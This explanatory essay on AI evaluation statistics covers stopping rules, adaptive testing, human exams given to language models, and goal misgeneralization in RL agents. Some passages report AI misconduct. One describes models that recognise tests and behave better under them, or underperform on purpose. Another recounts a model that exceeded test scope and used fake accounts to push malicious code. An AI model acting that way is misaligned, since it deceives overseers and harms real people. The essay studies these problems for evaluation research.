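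| Kind of score | Trials saved | Average change in score (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 59–84% | 0.006 |
| Marks from 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 0.001 |
| Continuous | 93–97% | 0.011 |

Across the nine settings, optstop would have saved 57 to 97 percent of the trials while changing the score by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. No setting had a success rate low enough to trigger the extra caution.

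The savings depend partly on how much testing the evaluator had planned. Asking each question once instead of ten times would save 90 percent of the trials without any stopping rule, and Pilditch expects optstop to save less on tests with fewer planned trials. With continuous scores, optstop stopped after only 54 to 142 answers, so some of the 200 questions were never asked.

The intervals can also be too narrow. In simulations where questions varied moderately in difficulty, intervals that should have contained the true success rate 94 percent of the time contained it only about 80 percent of the time.

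### Looking at the results more than once

Suppose an evaluator uses a significance test at the 5 percent level to compare two equally good models. If she runs the test once, after all the questions, she has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding a difference. If she runs it after each of ten equal batches of questions and stops as soon as she finds a difference, the chance rises to about 19 percent, because each test is another opportunity for random variation to produce a false result.

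In July 2026, researchers at IBM proposed a framework that avoids this problem. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, use group sequential testing, a method common in clinical trials. The evaluator decides in advance how many times she will look at the results. At look k, she calculates

$$Z_k=\frac{S_A-S_B}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2/N_k}}$$

where S<sub>A</sub> and S<sub>B</sub> are the two models' scores so far, N<sub>k</sub> is the number of examples, and σ̂² measures how much the results vary. Z is the difference between the models divided by its standard error. With a single look, a Z beyond 1.96 in either direction would count as a real difference. Arviv and colleagues use a correction that Stuart Pocock published in 1977, which sets one stricter limit for every look. With ten looks the limit is about 2.56, so each look has only about a 1 percent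 chance of a false result and the overall risk stays at 5 percent. In return, the evaluator needs somewhat more data to detect a small difference. Wald's limits do the same job for an examiner who checks after every answer.

Pilditch's program makes no such correction. He relies on the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the data and the prior assumptions, not on why the tester stopped. This defence is reasonable, but his method doesn't control how often an evaluator will find a difference between two equal models, as Pocock's limit does. A credible interval describes what she should believe after one test if its assumptions are right, and the simulations show that they can be wrong enough to matter. Stopping when the interval reaches a chosen width is at least harder to abuse than stopping when the evaluator gets the result she hoped for.

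The IBM framework offers six rules for different purposes.

| Rule | Testing stops when |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | One model is significantly better than the other |
| Equivalence margin | The difference is within a range too small to matter |
| Precision | The interval around a model's score is narrow enough |
| Threshold crossing | The score is confidently above or below a set mark |
| Futility | A worthwhile difference has become unlikely |
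| Diminishing returns | More examples would barely improve precision |

optstop uses the precision rule, with diminishing returns as its fallback. The nursing exam uses threshold crossing.

Arviv and colleagues applied their framework to records of 206 models that answer questions about images, on a benchmark of about 14,400 examples. Measuring a score to within 2.5 points took about 20 percent of the examples, and to within 1.5 points took about half. When they compared 1,000 pairs of leading models, the framework usually saved at least 60 percent of the work on pairs more than 2 points apart. It separated 76 percent of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55 percent.

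### Choosing questions to suit the model

Other researchers shorten tests by using relatives of the Rasch model to choose questions that suit each AI model, as the nursing exam does for each candidate. Pilditch cites work by Peiyu Li and colleagues that reduced the number of questions by up to 90 percent, and a method by Esma Balkır and colleagues that stops testing when the ability estimate reaches a set precision.

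These methods usually need an estimate of every question's difficulty beforehand, which researchers get from the answers of earlier models. The estimates are useful only if roughly the same questions are hard for a new model. Arviv and colleagues criticise methods that rely on past results because such methods assume that future models will resemble earlier ones. Pilditch notes that language models have "jagged" abilities, so a model may do very well at one task and fail at another that looks similar.

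An adaptive test could miss a model's mistakes on easy questions. For example, a model might have seen a benchmark's hardest questions during training but still get some easy ones wrong. After its first few right answers, the test would move on to harder questions and rarely return to the easy ones. The model would get a high ability estimate with a small standard error, and the evaluator might never see the mistakes.

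Evaluators could look for questions that work differently for one family of models, much as testers do for nurses trained abroad. But they have far fewer test-takers. The IBM study included only 206 models, and models built from the same underlying system aren't independent examples.

### What a precise score covers

For right-or-wrong questions, optstop measures the model's average success rate over the N questions in the test:

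$$\Theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i$$

Suppose a language model always gets 100 of 200 questions right and always gets the other 100 wrong. Its score on those questions is exactly 50 percent, however many times the evaluator repeats them. But if the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, its score on the whole pool could easily be 7 percentage points higher or lower. The evaluator can reduce that uncertainty only by adding more questions from the pool.

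This also helps explain how optstop could finish the science test, on which the model scored about 50 percent, after roughly 800 answers. Reaching the same width would have taken about 1,900 answers if each had come from a new question drawn from a larger pool.

Arviv and colleagues also assume that the answers are independent. Pilditch makes the weaker assumption that answers within a group are exchangeable, meaning that changing their order wouldn't change how probable they are. A test whose questions get harder violates this assumption, because an early stop would include only the easy ones. Shuffling the questions solves this, but the testing software that works with optstop doesn't shuffle them by default.

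Shuffling can't add a kind of question that the benchmark lacks. Suppose the concept is "request for help with a crime", and a benchmark contains 200 requests in plain English. One model has the concept, and another has a rival concept and refuses any request that contains a word from a list of alarming words. If both models give the right response to all 200 requests every time, optstop calculates the same interval for both and stops at the same point, because it uses only their scores. The models could still respond differently to a request in Welsh, or to one disguised as chemistry homework. To apply the interval to those requests, the evaluator would have to assume that they are exchangeable with the ones she tested, but she is trying to find out whether the model treats them alike.

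Even on the tested cases, a precise score may miss rule violations. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 runs of a benchmark in which AI systems act as customer-service agents for a phone company. The benchmark marked 231 runs as failures, and a program that checked each whole run against the company's rules flagged another 160. In one run that the benchmark counted as a success, the agent read that a customer's contract had ended and restored the phone line anyway. Two further checks flagged 16 more runs. Huang warns that the remaining 49 are not evidence of compliance, since the checks cover only some of the ways an agent can go wrong.

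### Models that can recognise a test

Some models can distinguish tests from real use, an ability evaluators call evaluation awareness. A model might detect a test from an invented company name or unusually tidy files. If it then behaves differently, tests and real requests are different kinds of case for the model, even when the task is the same.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of the runs it classifies as real use and in none of the runs it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 95 percent of tests, it misbehaves in only 0.1 percent of all test runs. It then has a 74 percent chance of completing 299 test runs without a failure, a result that would normally be enough to rule out an error rate above 1 percent.

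An evaluator who knew that the model recognised 95 percent of tests could allow for it. Runs that seem real to the model make up 5 percent of tests and all of real use, so they are 20 times as common in use. To show that the error rate in use is below 1 percent, she would have to show that the rate in testing is below 0.05 percent, which takes 5,990 clean runs. If the model recognised every test, no number of clean runs would be enough.

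Developers train models in artificial settings that may resemble the tests, and the training may teach models to behave well only in such settings. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks for alignment (how far a model's aims match what its developers intend).

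A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it is to tell why models' behaviour has improved. AISI had tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while the model had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they detected that they were being tested.

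Nine runs out of 43 is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 percent. More runs would give a more precise rate for Mythos 5 in this test, but more runs of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement about the newer models, because better training and better recognition of tests would both produce clean runs. To tell the two apart, evaluators would need tests that the models can't distinguish from real use, or evidence from real use.

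METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has relied on evidence from real use. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned an earlier model, METR said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use that had produced no major incidents. Real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it reveals only the failures that someone notices.

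### A verdict without confidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting on aims their developers didn't intend (misalignment). The argument drew on experience with earlier models, how Anthropic had trained the current ones, tests of their alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring. One limitation it listed was that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believed.

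Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

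The doubt about the methods is the more serious criticism. If a test would probably give a reassuring result whether the risk was high or low, that result is weak evidence about the level of risk. In Wald's terms, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so even many such results could leave the evaluator far from a decision.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. That reason holds even if a model's concepts differ from ours, as long as the model can't do catastrophic damage. It weakens as models become more capable. It also depends on capability tests, and a model that recognises those tests might do badly on purpose. Anthropic also lists this among its report's limitations, saying that the models might have "stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

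## Giving language models exams made for people

Developers often test language models with exams written for people, such as school exams, medical licensing exams and mathematics competitions. A student who does well on a good exam probably understands the subject, because teachers know how students tend to go wrong and can write questions that expose those mistakes. But a model might do equally well and still misunderstand the subject in a way that no student does.

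### A physics test built from students' mistakes

In *Force Concept Inventory*, Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) published a test of whether students understand Newton's concept of force, with 29 multiple-choice questions in everyday language. Each question has five answers, and for all but one question, only one answer is consistent with Newton's laws.

The wrong answers come from interviews with students. For example, two colliding vehicles push on each other equally hard, by Newton's third law, but many students think the heavier one pushes harder. Four questions offer an answer that fits this belief. Hestenes and colleagues list 28 such misconceptions and the wrong answers that suggest each one. When one of the researchers asked 20 students to explain their choices, their reasons were so predictable that it was "as if the students were reciting the results of previous interviews".

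A wrong answer is strong evidence of a misunderstanding, but a right answer is weaker evidence that a student understands the concept, because a guesser gets one question in five right and a misconception can sometimes lead to the right answer. The researchers meant one question to test whether students could combine two forces, but students could also get it right by assuming that the stronger force alone determines the motion.

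Hestenes and Halloun (1995), in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, proposed two thresholds for the total score. Students at 60 percent have barely begun to use Newton's concepts coherently. Those below it typically confuse velocity with acceleration and believe that things other than forces affect motion. They called students above 85 percent "confirmed Newtonian thinkers". The 1992 paper set the higher threshold at 80 percent. Even Harvard students averaged only 77 percent after a conventional introductory course.

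As on the nursing exam, a passing total can hide a serious gap. A student who always expects the heavier object to push harder, but is right about everything else, misses only the four questions on Newton's third law. She passes with 25 out of 29, or 86 percent. Such students may well exist, because this belief is one of the last that students give up. Hestenes and colleagues still found it in some physics graduate students. An examiner could fail her by scoring those four questions separately, but Hestenes and Halloun advise against dividing the test because its parts are much less reliable than the whole.

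### A dispute about high scores

In 1995, Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller questioned whether the test measures a single concept. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that the same students tend to get right or wrong. The questions did not fall into the six parts of the force concept that Hestenes and colleagues had identified, and seemed only loosely related to one another. Hestenes and Halloun replied that most of the students in these data didn't have Newton's concept, so there was no reason to expect coherent answers from them.

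Huffman and Heller then examined 103 university students who had scored above 85 percent, and found that even their answers to different questions were barely correlated. Halloun and Hestenes, in *The search for conceptual coherence in FCI data*, objected that the correlation means little when nearly everyone is right. If one student out of 500 misses two questions and the rest get both right, the correlation between those questions is 1. If instead one student misses the first question and another student misses the second, it is −0.002.

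They are right about the statistic, so the low correlations don't show that high scorers lack a coherent concept. The evidence that they have one comes mainly from interviews and a separate problem-solving test. PhysPort's *Force Concept Inventory (FCI)*, a page in a catalogue of physics tests, now gives the inventory the highest validation rating. But Halloun and Hestenes themselves advise teachers not to judge an individual student's understanding from the score alone.

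### When the same exam works for a language model

*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored more than 80 percent on the inventory. By the 1992 threshold, a student with that score would count as a Newtonian thinker. But the questions and answers have been online for years, so the model may have learned them in training. Students can memorise the answers too, but Halloun and Hestenes found that the benefit fades quickly, probably because the appeal of the wrong answers overrides what students have memorised. A model may have no misconceptions to override its memorised answers.

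Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, worked out when an exam made for people is a valid test of a language model. They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function f, which assigns 1 to texts that fit the concept under that interpretation and 0 to all others. For the concept of a haiku, a text might be a poem or a proposed definition of "haiku". The correct interpretation is f\*. F<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F<sub>l</sub> is the set that language models can have.

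A keystone set S is a minimal separating set for people. In this notation:

$$f\in F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every case in S correctly but has the wrong interpretation of the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

Keystones are a valid test for a model if every interpretation the model could have is one that a person could have, or F<sub>l</sub> ⊆ F<sub>h</sub>. If the model's interpretation belongs to F<sub>h</sub> and is right about every case in S, it must be f\*, by the definition of a keystone set. Mancoridis and colleagues state a stronger condition than necessary, F<sub>l</sub> = F<sub>h</sub>, which also requires the model to be capable of every human mistake.

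Even this condition is stricter than it needs to be. The exam is valid for models if and only if every wrong interpretation they could have fails on at least one keystone. Suppose people who misunderstand "37 or more" always use a different cutoff, so 36 and 37 form a keystone set. A model that says yes to every even number makes a mistake that no person makes, but it still fails the exam because it says yes to 36. A model that says yes only to odd numbers from 37 upwards would answer both keystones correctly, so the exam is invalid if models could have that interpretation.

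### Models that could define a concept but not use it

In their first experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They reasoned that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands the form and should be able to recognise one. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then measured how often the models failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

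| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify: say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate: write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit: change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete a poem with a word that rhymed with "out", and it chose "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said they don't.

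The researchers doubled the classification error so that 1 would mean no better than guessing. Critics have complained that this makes the results look worse than they are, and the original error rate of 28 percent is easier to interpret than the doubled figure of 0.55. But the other two rates aren't doubled, so the models did fail 40 percent of the time when they had to write or edit examples.

Some results for individual models come from very few answers. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes in writing examples of psychological biases, but it wrote at most 11 that counted. Even with 11, the zero-failure rule puts the 95 percent limit on its failure rate at about 24 percent. The right answers for biases are also debatable. For the classification task, three psychologists judged whether each Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the majority view counted as correct even if one disagreed.

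### Whether people would pass

A correct definition isn't a keystone for people in every subject, because they can sometimes state one without understanding the concept. Hestenes reported in 1998 that nearly 80 percent of college physics students could state Newton's third law at the start of an introductory course, but fewer than 15 percent fully understood it at the end. In the 1992 interviews, a third of the graduate students who didn't really understand why things float could still state Archimedes' principle.

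Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples, without testing people on the tasks, that a person who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes as the models. Their judgment is convincing for the word that should have rhymed with "out", but less so for some of the harder writing tasks. The conditions listed in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* could require a model to illustrate an obscure literary technique in a passage about gratitude that has no adjectives and contains the word "gravity". A person who understood the technique could easily break one of the other conditions.

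To address the objection that a definition alone is too weak a test, the researchers enlarged the keystone set and also required up to four correct classifications. They then checked in a simulation whether the model could answer ten more questions about the same concept. The extra requirements made only a modest difference.

Suppose a model fully understood 45 percent of the concepts and guessed about the rest. It would misclassify about 28 percent of examples, as the real models did. A guesser gets four yes-or-no questions right only one time in 16, so the model would understand 93 percent of the concepts on which it answered all four correctly, up from 45 percent of all concepts. The real models showed only a modest gain, so they probably didn't have this all-or-nothing pattern. They seem to have applied many concepts correctly in some cases and incorrectly in others, which makes a short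 test much less informative.

### Models that disagreed with themselves

A model that misapplies a concept might be consistently using a different concept, or it might have no consistent concept. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked each model whether its own examples and non-examples fitted the concept.

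The models contradicted themselves about 11 percent of the time, and the researchers doubled this rate to get a score of 0.22. GPT-4o disagreed with about a third of its own examples, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, disagreed with fewer than 2 percent. A low score shows only that a model is consistent, since a model with a stable but incorrect concept would agree with all of its own wrong examples.

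The contradictions are also a problem for the framework, because no single function f describes a model's interpretation if the model produces "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and later denies that they are one. A right answer to a keystone question then doesn't guarantee the same answer when the question is asked in another form.

The second experiment needed no human graders. The researchers took questions from MMLU, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions in academic subjects. When a model got one right, they had it write five related questions, answer them, and write a subtly wrong version of each answer. The model then graded the answers, and every grade that differed from the expected one counted as a failure. The reported failure rate of 0.62 is again double the share of unexpected grades, which was about 31 percent.

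Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. They argue that a model that rejects its own answer has made a mistake in either answering or grading, and that the true rate could be higher because a model may also accept its own wrong answers.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question about two people, where the first person's father's grandfather was the brother of the second person's mother's grandfather. It answered that the two would be third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong. The answer was right, since the two share great-great-grandparents.

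The rate isn't a lower bound on how often a model's answers are wrong. If a model answers 20 percent of questions wrongly and independently makes mistakes in 15 percent of its grading, exactly one of the two steps goes wrong 29 percent of the time, which is more than the error rate of either step. At best, the experiment gives a lower bound on how often the model makes at least one mistake, and that bound is 31 percent rather than 0.62.

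Even the 31 percent may include failures that don't reflect a misunderstanding. The grader had to reject any answer whose reasoning wasn't completely correct, so a right answer could fail because of one careless step. If the model was trying to write a wrong answer but accidentally wrote a right one, accepting it also counted as a failure. A student who makes a slip in an exam and catches it while checking her work would fail by this standard too.

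### The gap in newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. Later experiments show that some newer models still have the same gap, but those experiments used different tasks, so they don't show how much the original failure rates have changed.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models that can identify what a character in a story knows can also use this information to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one benchmark, the models did 21 to 72 percentage points worse at using the information than at identifying it. A Llama model identified it 99.4 percent of the time but used it correctly only 27.5 percent. Interventions such as asking for step-by-step reasoning closed part of the gap, but the researchers warn that this doesn't prove the models already had the knowledge they needed.

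In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), two small OpenAI models had to choose strategies for a market in which sellers compete by location. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30 percent of cases but carried one out only once in 135. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and under one set of instructions it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, 26 percent of the time. But the correct descriptions and the correct actions may not have come from the same cases. The study also lists a gap of about 15 percent under those instructions, presumably the cases where the model described a correct strategy but didn't follow it.

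People and models both sometimes fail to apply what they know, so these failures don't always show that a model has a misunderstanding people don't have. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that models had largely sound ideas about logic but made many errors when they wrote proofs in a simple formal language they hadn't seen before. It notes that even a brilliant logician would make some mistakes at first.

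Newer models can also accept bad definitions. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers altered the definitions of software terms and asked models to find the faulty ones. All the models accepted the same 69 faulty definitions, 62 of which were missing a piece of information. Models that reason before answering weren't always better. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one of the others rejected. But some of the altered definitions still sound plausible, so people might miss the faults too.

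Many students believe that an object's velocity is proportional to the force on it, whereas in Newton's physics its acceleration is. The Force Concept Inventory tests for this mistake. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini observations from an imaginary world where the students would be right, with F = mv replacing F = ma. The models had to work out the rules of this world and set them out in an organised way. They passed 6 of 15 trials.

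In four of its five trials, Gemini used F = ma even though the observations implied F = mv. An ordinary physics exam couldn't reveal this habit, because F = ma is always the right answer there. GPT-5.5's three failures were less worrying, because it found the right rules in all five trials and failed only for writing them out in a redundant and disorganised way.

### Whether AI errors resemble ours

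An exam for people is a safer test of a model if the model makes the same kinds of mistake that people do, and some recent evidence suggests that models often do. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 openly available models on everyday problems about cause and effect. Changing one word so that a different answer became correct caused similar failures in both. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that people and models made similar categories of error on 56 reasoning tasks that both sometimes got wrong. However, the order of the material affected models less strongly and less consistently than it affected people.

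People and models tend to find the same questions hard, but there are large exceptions. In *The Shared Word* (2026), which tested models on Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles that people had got wrong in all three attempts.

The closest comparison with the Force Concept Inventory supports the opposite conclusion. Tufino and colleagues tested three models on a newer physics inventory about relative motion, which was not online at the time, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. The researchers asked each of the 21 questions 30 times and compared the results with those of 267 first-year physics students.

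| Test-taker | Average score | Questions with a score below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off | 73% | 5 |
| Students | 62% | 7 |

GPT-5.2 made different mistakes from the students. On each of six questions, it chose one particular wrong answer at least 40 percent of the time, and that answer was never the students' most common wrong answer. One question shows a drone flying straight across a river and asks how fast it seems to be moving to someone in a boat going downstream. About 84 percent of students correctly answered that it seems faster than it does from the bank. GPT-5.2 answered all 30 times that this was impossible to determine without numbers.

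The model had misread the drawing and then applied the right physics to the wrong directions. Tufino and colleagues found that most of the models' errors were of this kind. Such errors don't show that the models lacked the concept of relative velocity, but they are a problem for anyone who relies on a model to read diagrams.

Wording also affected the model's answers. The English translation of one question used the word "comoving", which has a technical meaning in some accounts of Einstein's relativity. GPT-5.2 got this question wrong 97 percent of the time, although 87 percent of the Italian students had answered it correctly. When the researchers changed the word to "attached", the model was right 80 percent of the time. The original question lacked measurement invariance because it tested the model's vocabulary instead of the physics it had tested in the students.

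With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.2's average rose to about 85 percent, but it still almost never got the drone question right. Hestenes and colleagues expect a student with a very high score to slip only occasionally, whereas a model with the same score can consistently fail one question.

If a model makes broadly the same errors as people, that is encouraging but not enough to make an exam for people valid for the model. The model could share nearly all of our misconceptions and have one more that the exam doesn't detect. Exam writers are unlikely to have written a question for a misconception they had never seen in a student.

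*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives a reason to expect such mistakes. In people, the abilities to explain something, predict it and reason about it usually go together, so a tester can infer one from another. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a language model's answers come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, which can reinforce or override one another. A model might then define a rhyme scheme with one set of mechanisms and write a poem with another. They conclude that people deciding whether to trust a model need both its answers and evidence about which mechanisms produce them.

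Testers could also collect models' mistakes and write questions to catch them, as Hestenes and colleagues did for students. The physicists told teachers not to repeat the interviews with every class, because students everywhere have the same misconceptions. A list of a model's mistakes would go out of date much sooner. Google withdrew the version of Gemini 3 Pro in the relative-motion study less than four months after releasing it.

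## Two AI systems that passed and had learned something else

It is often hard to tell exactly what a large language model has learned instead of the intended concept. Two earlier experiments used systems simple enough for researchers to find out. One played a video game, and the other gave taxi directions in Manhattan. Both did very well on the usual tests.

### A coin that never moved

In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat actions that led to a reward. The game generated new levels throughout training, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. But in every training level, the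 coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the monsters and got to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The rival concept "go right" had earned exactly the same rewards in training as "get the coin". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment as its example of the problem.

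Suppose a tester tried one of these agents on levels with the coin in its usual place, and it got the coin about 3,000 times in a row. By the zero-failure rule, she could be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 0.1 percent of such levels. She would be right, but she wouldn't know how it performs when the coin is elsewhere, because an agent that had learned to go right and one that had learned to get the coin would both have passed.

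Once the researchers knew about the problem, they could easily reduce it. When they placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents were much better at pursuing it in the test levels, and more random placement helped further. The original training levels had varied in many ways, but not in the one feature that separated the two goals.

A little variety in training isn't always enough to teach the intended concept. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze game where it was always in the top right corner, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. When the cheese was moved around within an area near the corner during training, the agents still relied on location until that area was quite large.

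In another maze, the goal in training was a yellow diagonal line, which could be anywhere. The researchers then made the agent choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, following colour over shape. The training was consistent with either "the line" or "the yellow thing" as the goal, so this was a mistake only if the designer wanted lines.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found that an agent's apparent preference for a colour can come from relying on one colour channel of the image. A digital image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red channel or the green one. Which channel an agent relied on was arbitrary.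 When offered a red line and a green line, about as many agents preferred red as preferred green, and many had no strong preference. The training of these agents differed only in its random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it gets.

A verdict on one agent may therefore not hold for another trained by the same procedure. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one combined high capability with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. A developer who tested 20 of the 512 at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of including it.

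Which rival a system learns is partly predictable, though. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, many of them in two stages with a different goal in each, then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found. Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second. A simple model given only an agent's training history predicted its choices well. So far the model covers only small mazes with a few colours and shapes, but if something like it worked for larger systems, a tester could estimate which rivals were most likely and test for those first.

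### Asking a person to choose the goal

The company Aligned AI proposed a method that generates the rival goals automatically. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe it in *CoinRun* and call it ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had moved, without receiving any rewards. ACE compared what the agent saw there with what it had seen in training and produced two candidate goals, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person could look at a picture of success under each goal and choose the coin. The agent then trained on the new levels with the chosen goal as its reward.

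The researchers tested this agent and three others on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, jumping at random | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

An agent that ignores the coin (first row) scores nearly as high as the standard agent, because the coin is often in its path. The standard agent's 59.1 percent is therefore little evidence that it half understood the task.

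Armstrong and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the CoinRun problem as solved. Their best agent still missed the coin on 28 percent of levels, and the score doesn't distinguish an agent that dies on its way to the coin from one that isn't looking for it. The company also ran the test itself and called the method proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check. More about ACE has since become public. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), written with university researchers, describes a method of that name that learns several concepts that fit the same training data.

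A more basic limitation is that ACE used levels where the coin had already moved. If the coin had first moved after the agent was in use, there would have been no such levels to show the person in advance. Rejectron, the algorithm that abstains where hypotheses disagree, also needs to see the new cases before it can find a rival. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that other methods for generating rivals are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data.

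Once there is a list of rivals, picking the best one is cheap. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which describes an earlier method of this kind, gives a formula for the number of random labelled cases it takes:

$$m=\frac{2\,(\ln 2N+\ln (1/\delta))}{\Delta^2}$$

N is the number of rivals, Δ is the difference in error rate between the best and the second best on the new cases, and δ is the chance of picking the wrong one. If Δ is 40 percentage points and δ is 5 percent, choosing between two rivals takes 55 labelled cases, and choosing among a thousand takes only 133. But the formula only helps to pick the best concept on the list, which may still be wrong. That would happen in CoinRun if the only rivals were "go right" and "go to the wall".

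### Taxi directions without a street map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example was a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "east, north, north". The networks worked like language models, predicting each turn from everything before it, and never saw a map. One network learned from the shortest routes for real taxi rides, and another learned from routes that wandered at random.

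Both did extremely well by the usual measures. Nearly 100 percent of their next turns were legal. When the first network planned whole trips between pairs of places that weren't in its training data, 97 percent of its routes were the shortest possible. Someone might reasonably have concluded that it had learned the street map.

Checking one turn at a time is a weak test, however, as Vafa and colleagues show with an imaginary game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, still makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time, because columns are seldom full. A tester may have to look many moves ahead to find out whether a program can tell two boards apart.

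The researchers therefore treated the street map as a finite-state machine, like the turnstile that needed three tests. The state is the car's position and destination, which together determine the directions that can follow. The researchers used two kinds of test.

The compression test uses two routes that bring the car to the same intersection with the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both routes, so the network should allow the same ones after each. The distinction test uses two routes that lead to different states. Some continuations are possible after only one of these routes, and the network should allow them only after that route. Vafa and colleagues counted the network as allowing a continuation if it gave every turn in it a probability above 1 percent.

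| Measure (a perfect map scores 1) | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Treats routes to the same state alike | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Finds the real differences between states | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Differences it makes between states are real | 0.35 | 0.99 |

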